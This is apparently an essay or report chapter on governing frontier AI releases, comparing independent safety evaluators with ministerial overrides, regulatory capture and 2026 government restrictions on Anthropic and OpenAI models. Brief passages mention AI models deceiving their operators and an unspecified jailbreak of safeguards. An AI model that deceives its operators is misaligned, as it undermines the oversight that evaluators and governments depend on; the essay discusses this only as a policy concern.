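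If the benefit is 9, the minister would gain 5 by overriding the evaluator and lose only 3. To spare the public the full risk of 4, the evaluator offers a restricted release, for example to vetted hospitals, with a benefit of 4 and a risk of 2. This gives the minister 2 of the 5. An override would now add only 3, which equals the loss from overriding, and the minister accepts the offer. The public bears half the risk, and no override appears in the record. An unused clause on interest rates may have worked in the same way.

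If an override costs nothing, the minister releases every model whose benefit is above 4. The evaluator's verdict then has no effect, and developers learn to spend their money persuading the minister. If an override costs 100, no exception is possible. A model that could stop a cyberattack on an ally's power grid might have a benefit of 50, but it would stay blocked because the minister's gain of 46 is less than the cost.

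The comparison is imperfect because Lohmann's governor can choose any inflation rate, whereas an evaluator that can only pass or fail a model cannot offer a restricted release. When the benefit is 9, such an evaluator must either accept an override or find a reason to pass the model, most easily by lowering its estimate of the risk. A law that relied on this mechanism would need to let the evaluator set conditions on release.

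Everyone in Lohmann's model also sees the size of the recession, whereas a minister usually learns the risk of an AI model from the evaluator. If the evaluator reported a risk of 7 instead of 4, the minister would expect to gain only 2 from releasing the model with a benefit of 9 and would leave the verdict alone. Economists have extended Lohmann's model to governments that know less than their central banks, and found that secrecy gives the bank more freedom. Secret tests would similarly give an AI evaluator more protection from ministers, but also more opportunity to get its own way by exaggerating risks.

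Overriding an evaluator may also do more political damage to some ministers than to others. A popular minister with a large majority might suffer little, and a minister about to retire might suffer none. Developers would then have to follow politics as closely as they follow the tests, unless the law itself attached serious consequences to overriding.

### Who plans around a verdict

Developers have the most obvious interest in knowing what will happen to a model, because they rent computers, sign contracts with customers and announce dates months ahead. After President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A known delay of 30 days is much easier to plan for than one that might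 be nothing or three months, even if the average is the same.

Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), addressed its advice on the order to investors, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses that use AI, as well as to developers. Investors had a particular reason for concern that month because OpenAI and Anthropic were both exploring a stock market listing. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, called the government's oversight another complication for those plans. Investors in a company with one flagship product want to know who can take it off the market and why.

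Insurers care more about what a verdict means than about when it is issued. Suppose a model that deserved its pass has a 1% chance of causing a large claim in a year, and one that deserved to fail has a 10% chance. An insurer that trusts the verdicts sets its price for a 1% risk. If it believes that one released model in ten passed because of secret political pressure, it estimates an average risk of 1.9% and has to charge nearly twice as much for every model, including the safe ones. An announced override does much less damage, because the insurer can raise the price for that model alone.

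Most foreign governments cannot test frontier models themselves, so they often have to rely on another country's verdict, and their citizens cannot vote out a minister who changes it. Even Britain, which can test the models, was caught unprepared in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. Britain had no published rule from which to judge how long the wait would last.

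### Independent central banks and inflation

The best evidence that a government can gain by limiting its own power comes from central banks. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Those with more independent central banks, such as Germany and Switzerland, had lower average inflation than those with less independent ones, such as Spain and New Zealand. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, so lower inflation seemed to come without harm to either.

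Economists still disagree about whether central bank independence causes low inflation. Alex Cukierman found in 1992 that, in a wider group of countries that included poorer ones, legal independence was not associated with lower inflation, possibly because some governments ignored the law. Even in rich countries, a public that hates inflation may both vote for governments that keep it low and insist on an independent central bank. Many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and Germany might have had stable prices under almost any arrangement. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that the financial industry's opposition to inflation explained both low inflation and central bank independence. If either explanation is right, a country with different politics could copy the German law and see little reduction in inflation.

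Sudden changes are better evidence than averages, because a nation's attitude to inflation changes slowly. On 6 May 1997 the British government unexpectedly announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Judging by government bond prices, investors' long-run inflation expectations fell within days. Turkey moved in the opposite direction. President Erdoğan removed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and later that year the bank cut its main rate from 19% to 14% while inflation was rising. Annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Energy prices explain some of this rise, but inflation was far lower in other countries that imported energy.

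In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues calculate that a central bank's inability to commit causes a large loss of welfare compared with inflation targeting. Their estimate comes from a model of the economy, not a comparison of countries. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) describe central bank independence as widely successful, but say this success has appeared under threat in recent years.

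It seems that central bank independence helps keep inflation low where politicians would otherwise let it rise, but that a law granting independence is not enough on its own. No country has yet had an AI evaluator with binding powers for long enough to produce similar evidence. The argument for one therefore depends on how similar the two cases are, especially on whether developers adjust their safeguards to what they expect the government to do, as wage bargainers adjust their demands to the inflation they expect.

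### Two American interventions in June 2026

The American government limited access to new frontier models twice in June 2026, both times without having published criteria. The timing of its executive order on testing was also unpredictable. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that the White House invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May, abruptly postponed it, and issued a nearly identical order on 2 June.

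Ten days later, Anthropic received the export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had unveiled only days before. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, the company switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind, so Anthropic had no known precedent from which to predict it.

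Anthropic gave its side the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, but had received only verbal evidence of it. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It added that the US government, AISI, private evaluators and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request.

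If this account is right, the government set aside something close to a pass from its own testers, although they had issued no formal verdict. It may have had intelligence that it couldn't share. But Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable, told reporters that he had found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

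On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked for this because of the model's advanced capabilities. O'Brien put the number of approved customers at about 20. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the company had tested the model against the Chromium and Firefox browsers and concluded that the model did not reach its "Cyber Critical" threshold.

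It is not quite clear how much control the government had over the list of customers. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The congresswoman Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model, without any law, process or oversight.

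According to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026), federal regulators reportedly considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Anthropic's restricted models. Yet Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI received a request. The difference may have been justified because Anthropic's models were already in public use and OpenAI's was not. It may also have reflected the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. With a published standard, outsiders could have checked which explanation was right.

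The lifting of the restrictions was just as hard to predict. On the day OpenAI announced its limited release, the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version of Mythos, stayed offline for a few more days. This order makes sense if officials worried more about the number of users than about the strength of the model, but Anthropic's customers had no rule that would have let them work that out.

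Some late or partial releases are the company's own decision. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI released the model in phases in September, which companies often do for their own reasons. Later that month, OpenAI dropped its plans for GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found problems with safety and alignment, according to *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (Gizchina, 2026). Customers who had planned for an October release were no better off than if a politician had stopped it.

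### A framework that developers cannot read

Both interventions came before the government had finished the voluntary testing framework that the executive order called for. OpenAI said it hoped to help develop "a repeatable process" for later models. As late as 29 July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described weeks of uncertainty about how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary.

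Finishing the framework in August did little to help most developers, because the White House kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start to use it. The White House later previewed it to selected technology companies, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. The large companies could then plan around rules that most of their smaller competitors had not seen.

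After Protect Democracy sued, the government gave it 132 pages of records. Marcus read them and found that they revealed very little of the framework (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

Even if officials applied a secret rule with perfect consistency, it would not produce most of the gain in Kydland and Prescott's argument, because people can only adjust their behaviour to a rule they know about. A classified law against building on a flood plain, for example, would not deter anyone from building there. Secrecy also makes the rule easier to change. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that classification gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

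Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts that the cyber tests should stay classified, but objects that the director of the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that NIST publish the qualifications for the "trusted partners" that get models early. A hospital or a power company could then find out in advance whether it was eligible.

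### When the tests themselves keep changing

Supporters of ministerial control can reply that evaluators are unpredictable too. A developer may start training a model in January with one set of tests in mind and find in July that the evaluator uses another. A researcher may publish a new jailbreak the week before the verdict. If the developer can't predict the verdict either way, it gains little from knowing that a minister can't change it.

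The easiest standards to predict are those that barely measure danger, such as the European Union's threshold for training computation. California and New York have similar thresholds, set ten times as high at 10²⁶ operations (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). A developer can work out before training whether a model will cross any of these thresholds.

An evaluator can improve its tests without giving up predictability altogether. Kydland and Prescott's rules can tell policymakers in advance how to respond to whatever they observe, as long as policymakers don't choose a new rule after people have acted on the old one. An evaluator could similarly commit to a procedure for changing its tests. It might number each version, publish the reasons for every change and give three months' notice of ordinary ones. Urgent changes would need an exception. If testers discover in March that a simple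 trick gets nerve-agent instructions out of most models, they shouldn't have to wait until June to add it to the tests.

A developer could still fail because of the March discovery, but it would know that its competitors faced the same test, and it could repair the weakness and try again. If a minister released a rival's model because the rival had promised to build a data centre, the developer would have nothing to repair.

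### Predictably wrong

Predictability has no value by itself. A minister who always sides with developers is predictable, and developers respond by skipping safeguards. A strict evaluator can be just as predictable and make the same mistake every time.

Critics have accused central banks of focusing on one danger and neglecting others. Hansen, in *The Economic Consequences of Banking Crises*, found that banking crises led to larger rises in unemployment and bigger falls in lending and share prices in countries with more independent central banks. Hansen's explanation is that these banks focus so much on inflation that they respond weakly to other dangers. An article from the Cato Institute recalled that critics blamed central bankers for the 2008 crisis, which happened while they controlled most of the tools of economic policy.

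An AI evaluator with a narrow mandate could fail in the same way. If the law required it to concentrate on chemical weapons, it might be strict about chemistry questions and slow to react to a model that deceived its operators. It could also apply a standard that no developer can meet. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and has argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. Under such a standard, a promise never to make exceptions would reduce the number of models without improving safeguards.

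Lohmann's override helps with part of this. It makes the evaluator yield when the minister has a lot to gain, as with the model whose benefit was 9. It does nothing about smaller mistakes, however often the evaluator repeats them. Suppose the evaluator blocks 20 models a year, each with a benefit of 6 and a risk of 4, and their developers cannot reduce the risk. The minister would gain 2 by releasing any one of them but lose 3 by overriding the evaluator, so all 20 verdicts stand and the public loses 40 in total. Reducing what the minister loses by overriding would allow these models to be released, but it would also bring back the temptation to release models that their developers could have made safer. A better remedy is to change the standard for every developer, openly and before the next round of tests.

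## Capture in both directions

A minister can correct a biased evaluator only if the minister doesn't share the bias. Developers, campaigners and funders try to influence both. Political scientists call it capture when one of these groups consistently sways the judgement of a body that should be independent. The term usually refers to a regulator that has become too lenient towards an industry, but an evaluator or minister can also be captured by people who want stricter treatment of AI than the public would choose.

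### From Stigler to a stricter test

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971. Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests, though he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. His argument depends on who has a reason to act. Suppose a loophole in AI safety rules saves five developers $100 million each and costs 60 million people $10 each. The public loses $600 million and the developers gain only $500 million, but each developer has enough at stake to lobby for the loophole, while no member of the public has enough at stake to lobby against it.

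Stigler also explained why an industry might prefer rules to money. American quotas on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who could enter it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had allowed no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

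A captured regulator can therefore be very strict, provided the burden falls mainly on newcomers. Even rules that do some good can have this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the economist Sam Peltzman's example of American drug regulation, where large companies can afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones. If complying with an AI law costs $5 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $5 billion and 10% for one earning $50 million.

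Stigler thought one could infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this test far too easy to meet, because nearly every rule benefits somebody. They compare the problem to a murder inquiry in which a son who quarrelled with his father days before the murder is a reasonable suspect, but no court would convict him on that evidence alone.

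By their definition, capture requires regulation to move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A researcher who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. The researcher should also show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

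Suppose AISI's reports on one developer became milder after the developer hired two of the institute's former staff. That would be a good reason to investigate, but the models might have improved, or the developer might have wanted the two people for their technical skill.

Defining the public interest is hard too. Writing for ProMarket, a website on competition and regulation, Carpenter suggested looking at the statutes the legislature has passed. That doesn't help with AISI or the American centre, which have no statutes of their own. Working out what the regulator would have done without the lobbying is also difficult, as The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* discusses. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, the test is so demanding that probably no case passes it without controversy.

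Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real capture, but think false accusations are more common. There is some evidence for this. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rule-making at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups were more likely to call a rule captured when they had not got their way.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulator than without one, and strong if the public would be better off with the regulator abolished or replaced. Suppose an honest evaluator would stop eight of ten dangerous models. If lobbying reduces that to six, the capture is weak. If the evaluator passes all ten, and hospitals trust its verdicts enough to drop their own checks, the capture is strong.

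Nobody has shown that any AI evaluator or minister meets the full test. There is evidence of motive and opportunity, and some of it is quite good.

### Evaluators who depend on developers

Private evaluators are the most exposed to capture, because developers can often choose who tests their models. In the imaginary bioweapons trial, the model failed if graders counted ten successes and passed if they counted eight. A developer that can choose between two honest evaluators will hire the one that counts eight. After a few years, the one that counts ten may have no customers, even though neither evaluator has changed its judgement to please anyone.

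Something similar happened to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and if one agency refused the top rating, the bank would go to another, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Investors relied on the ratings, and both the ratings and the securities collapsed with the housing market. Kalkar and colleagues see the same incentive in AI evaluation, where developers mostly choose and pay the evaluators. They propose requiring companies to pay into a fund. Its administrator would choose the evaluator and pay for completed work regardless of the result.

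A developer can also exploit a test without influencing the tester. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) defines evaluator capture as a risk that comes from depending on the evaluated companies for revenue. One of its examples is Meta's private testing, before Llama 4's release, of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Chatbot Arena scores depend partly on luck. If all 27 variants were equally good and a developer published only the highest score, that score would on average exceed the true one by about twice the typical random error. Chatbot Arena measures users' preferences rather than danger, but a safety test that developers could retake in private would have the same weakness.

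The paper also reports a simulation of a market with a captured evaluator, in which language models made the decisions. One developer's market share rose by 8 percentage points on average, while the share of its resources devoted to safety fell by about 2 points. Across all developers, the safety share fell by about 1 point. A simulation is weak evidence about real companies, and this one suggests a modest effect.

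Government institutes depend on developers for access to models, though not for fees. A developer might respond to a severe report by providing its next model late, or by not providing the version with refusals switched off. Nothing public suggests that AISI has softened a report to protect its access. An institute can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its reports. When the White House asked two companies to withhold new models in September 2026, a US official said, according to Kelly, that this had "been our policy with every new frontier model".

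Closer access to developers also creates a risk of capture. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges similar to employees'. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to provide such evaluations. These evaluators should see far more than an outsider with a few weeks of access, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions already exist over what they may publish. Evaluators who work in the same office as developers for a year may also start to adopt their view of which risks are tolerable.

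Movement of staff has a similar effect. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, and AISI's Jade Leung both once worked at OpenAI. An institute that refused to hire such people would know much less about how developers build and test models. Financial interests are easier to regulate than friendships. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares. They would also stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, just as American law stops financial auditors from selling some services to the companies they audit.

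Some openness to influence may even be useful in an evaluator. In the model from *Regulatory capture and quality* (2017), an interest group that hopes to win over an official has a reason to produce more information. A developer might hand over only the legal minimum if it knew that nothing could change the evaluator's mind. This argument is stronger when testing is voluntary than when the evaluator can demand the information.

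### Evaluators who share a view of AI risk

Stigler mostly wrote about industries, but accepted that another "group of like-minded people" might use the state for its own purposes. Carpenter and Moss likewise mention activists who value safety more than the public does. Some people who work on AI worry most about catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or a loss of human control. Others worry more about discrimination, fraud and harm to children, and others think both groups exaggerate. An evaluator that recruited from only one of these groups could reach one-sided verdicts without outside pressure.

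In the imaginary trial, staff could pass or fail the model on the same evidence, depending on how bad they thought each kind of mistake would be. If the law doesn't specify how cautious the evaluator must be, the verdict may therefore depend on whom it hires.

Shared funders can narrow the range of views further. The American philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest private funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. It helped Apollo Research get started and supported the Alignment Research Center, from which METR developed. This funding does not show that Open Philanthropy influenced any finding, and hardly anyone else was paying for such work at the time. But if several evaluators exist because of one funder's view of which risks matter, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among evaluators with separate funders.

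British parliamentarians evidently suspected early on that a government could be biased in this way, paying too much attention to distant catastrophes and too little to the power of large developers. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found that the government's approach to language models had come to focus too much on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated. Its report also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture as a few companies competed to dominate the market, and called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models.

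Kalkar and colleagues find political and ideological conflicts harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which disclosure and recusal can manage. One reason is that somebody can look up a shareholding, but a belief about AI risk is harder to establish and may be the result of good evidence. A tester who has watched models deceive their operators has reason to worry about loss of control. Removing that tester for bias would also remove the experience, and few experts would be left if everyone with a firm opinion had to stand aside.

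Their paper proposes safeguards, but these would not eliminate bias. Lawmakers, not evaluators, would decide which risks need independent testing. Evaluators would state their value judgements openly and record the evidence and choices behind each finding. Their findings would count as "evidence, not verdicts", leaving regulators, courts and insurers to decide what follows. This would limit the damage a biased evaluator could do, though a choice about how to grade an impure sample would still affect the finding. An evaluator could also ask people with opposing views of AI risk to grade the same samples separately, without knowing which volunteers had used the model. If their counts differed greatly, readers would know that the finding depended heavily on who graded the samples.

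The paper's four authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and they want evaluators to spend more time on everyday uses of AI and less on catastrophic risks from frontier systems. That change would create more work for organisations like theirs. They may still be right, but their case shows how hard it is to find a judge of ideological bias who has no stake in the result.

### Ministers, lobbyists and later jobs

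Ministers meet more lobbyists than scientists do, and they need campaign money and often a job after leaving office. ProMarket's (2021) account of Stigler's theory lists lobbying, campaign finance and "employment in the political afterlife" among the ways an industry can reward politicians. A few producers can organise such rewards much more easily than millions of consumers can.

AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on American elections, on both sides of the debate over AI rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Donors often support politicians who already agree with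 them, so these donations don't show that anyone changed their mind. But a minister deciding on a company's model would know about that company's political spending.

Rishi Sunak's career shows how a later job can raise suspicion without evidence of wrongdoing. As prime minister, Sunak founded AISI and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" AI. In 2025 he took a paid, part-time post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. Former ministers had to seek advice about new jobs from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) reports that Sunak had met Anthropic at one roundtable with other companies in May 2023, and that the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specific to Anthropic. Anthropic approached him only after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably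 see the job as a reward for his decisions in office.

The committee was more worried about access. Anthropic had signed an agreement with the British government in February 2025, after Sunak left office, and countries were debating how to regulate AI. For two years from his last day as a minister, the committee therefore barred Sunak from lobbying the government for Anthropic, starting any contact with it on the company's behalf, or advising on bids for government work. During that time, he could advise Anthropic only on strategy, economics and geopolitics. He was never to use privileged information from his time in office. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had set up.

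These conditions are sensible, but all except the ban on using privileged information expired in July 2026, two years after Sunak left office, and so covered less than a year of the job. They also address only what a former minister does for a company. A minister who hopes for such a job may treat the industry leniently while in office, and conditions imposed afterwards can't undo that. Sunak's reluctance to regulate suited developers, but many people with no prospect of a job in AI agreed with it.

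Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to join Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. ARIA does not evaluate frontier models. His move to Anthropic became public on 2 September 2026. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI. The committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), described the new job as a global lobbying role and his plan to stay on as ARIA's chair as "a clear conflict of interest". Onwurah asked what protected the commercially valuable information that ARIA holds, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve.

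Clifford resigned as chair on 6 September. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quoted the committee's chair as saying that "questions remain". The science minister, Chris McDonald, later told Onwurah in a reply that officials had known about the job since 31 July (McDonald, 2026). In August they had agreed measures that would let Clifford keep both roles, such as standing aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic. He would now stay until 6 November under tighter rules, which barred new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and required fortnightly reports to the department. McDonald also ordered a review of how the department handles conflicts, but did not say when recusal would not be enough.

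No evidence has emerged that Clifford favoured Anthropic at ARIA, and he told the government about his new job before starting it. Officials accepted the arrangement, but it lasted only four days after it became public. Clifford said he resigned to avoid distracting from ARIA's work. Publicity seems to have had more effect than the private assessment, which is a reason to publish conflict-of-interest arrangements when officials agree them.

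### Ministers and public alarm

Ministers also have reasons to be too strict. If a minister allows the release of a model that then helps terrorists, the public will know whom to blame. If the minister blocks a model that would have found a cure for a disease, the patients will probably never find out. A cautious minister can therefore do a lot of harm without losing many votes, even if no lobby is involved.

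Public fear strengthens this incentive. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how attention to AI risk surged after 9 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic over fears of human extinction. The heads of frontier AI companies drew more attention to the risk by calling for a slowdown. The newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, has long campaigned on these risks, but others noticed the change too.

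A minister who becomes stricter because voters are worried is not captured, since responding to voters is part of the job. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed development. Respondents gave up nothing by answering, and they might think differently if a useful model disappeared. But the poll makes it harder to argue that a strict minister must be serving a small group of activists. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that a group had deliberately moved policy beyond what an informed public would want.

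On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). The argument is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source developers. Sacks also held the company chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. He was replying to a post in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks repeated the charge the following August (Fortune, 2026).

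Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after the accusation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics", as quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

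Sacks could point to a plausible motive for Anthropic, since fixed compliance costs favour large companies and Anthropic had openly backed SB 53, a Californian safety law. But the law's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so most start-ups escape them, which weakens his case. Amodei told KQED that the bill struck a good balance partly because it distinguished between large and small companies, and that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition. He had mixed feelings about an earlier, stricter bill, whose precise tests he thought would soon be out of date.

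None of this shows what Anthropic privately intended. A company can sincerely fear AI and also notice that regulation would hurt its competitors. But Sacks offered little evidence that Anthropic intended to exclude them, and he came from an industry that invests in start-ups. If Anthropic did hope to profit from official alarm, it gained little in June 2026, when US government restrictions led it to take its own newest models offline.

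### How one-way overrides change a lobby's chances

An override power can give a lobby another way to get the verdict it wants, or another obstacle to getting it, depending on which verdicts the minister may change. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter treat executive review, including review of an agency's failure to act, as one possible remedy for capture.

Suppose a lobby wants a dangerous model released. It has a 10% chance of capturing the evaluator and a 10% chance of capturing the minister, and success with one doesn't affect its chances with the other. An honest evaluator would fail the model, and an honest minister would want it kept off the market.

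If the evaluator's verdict is final, the lobby succeeds with probability 0.1. If the minister can relax verdicts but not tighten them, the lobby needs to capture only one of the two, because a captured evaluator would pass the model and a captured minister would set aside a failure. The lobby then loses only if both are honest, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it succeeds with probability 0.19.

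If the minister can only tighten verdicts, an honest minister can block a model that a captured evaluator has passed. The lobby then has to capture both, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the minister can also loosen them, the minister's view always prevails, so the lobby needs to capture only the minister and the probability is 0.1 again.

The figures for the one-way powers reverse for a lobby that wants to keep a safe model off the market. The table assumes that this lobby has the same chances of capturing each of them.

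| Minister's power | Undue leniency | Undue strictness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Can only relax verdicts | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Can only tighten verdicts | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Can do both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

No row is best for everyone. If undue leniency and undue strictness did equal harm and the opportunities for them were equally common, every row would come out the same, because the two probabilities add up to 0.2 in each. If releasing a dangerous model instead does nine units of harm and blocking a safe one does one, the expected harm is 1.72 with a power to relax, 1.00 with no override and 0.28 with a power to tighten. The order reverses for someone who thinks blocking a safe model is twice as bad as releasing a dangerous one, with 0.21 for a power to relax, 0.30 for no override and 0.39 for a power to tighten.

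The table also assumes that an honest minister always notices when the evaluator has gone wrong. If the minister notices only half the time, the lobby for leniency succeeds against a power to tighten with a probability of 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.055, more than five times the figure in the table. Under a power to relax, its probability of success is still 0.19, because a captured minister doesn't need to notice anything. A minister without technical advisers therefore provides less protection than the table suggests, but is just as useful to a lobby.

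If a minister can relax the evaluators' verdicts, lobbyists can concentrate on whichever of the two is easier to influence. A developer that can't persuade the evaluators may find a minister who wants a new data centre more sympathetic. If the minister can only tighten verdicts, the developer has to spend money and effort on both.

### When the minister chooses the evaluator

The figure of 0.01 depends on the minister and the evaluator being independent of each other, which is doubtful in both Britain and the United States. AISI is part of a government department, and in September 2026 the Cabinet Office made Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The White House removed one director of the American centre after four days. A lobby that captured the minister would have a good chance of influencing the evaluator too, though none of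 this shows that a lobby has captured anyone.

Suppose a captured minister appoints a friendly head of the evaluator, which raises the probability that the evaluator is captured to 0.7. Under an honest minister, it stays at 0.1. The lobby for leniency now captures both minister and evaluator with a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so a power to tighten verdicts protects the public much less than it seemed. A power to relax them still gives the lobby a 0.19 chance of a lenient verdict. With no override, that chance rises from 0.10 to 0.16, because the minister can influence the verdict through the appointment.

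Besides being linked through appointments, ministers and evaluators read the same news and often meet the same developers and campaigners. A month like September 2026 could make both more fearful at once, which would make ministers' power to relax verdicts less useful against undue strictness.

An honest minister could weaken the link through appointments. In the model in *Regulatory capture and quality*, the politician does best by choosing an official who starts out more hostile to the interest group than the politician is but can still be persuaded by good information. A minister who was friendly to developers could therefore appoint a sceptical evaluator. But a captured minister would have no reason to do so, and the public most needs an independent evaluator when the minister is captured.

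Giving the evaluator's head a fixed term that outlasts the minister also helps, but only with some kinds of override. Suppose the previous minister chose the head, the evaluator has a 0.16 chance of being captured, and the lobby independently has a 0.1 chance of capturing the new minister. If the minister can tighten verdicts, the lobby's chance of getting the dangerous model released falls from 0.07 to 0.016. If the minister can relax them, it rises from 0.19 to 0.244, because the lobby can now succeed through either the previous minister or the new one.

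## When is a safety verdict politicised?

A safety verdict is politicised if the same evidence would have led to a different verdict had different political interests been at stake. The word needs this narrow meaning to be useful, because people tend to complain about politics when they dislike a result. Such complaints more often concern a single verdict, whereas accusations of capture usually concern how an institution behaves over several years.

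### The swap test

This definition suggests testing a verdict by asking whether it would change if the evidence stayed the same but the company, party or country were different. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used the same idea to study hiring in an experiment published in 2004. They sent employers thousands of invented CVs with randomly assigned names. Applicants with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else in the CVs could explain the difference.

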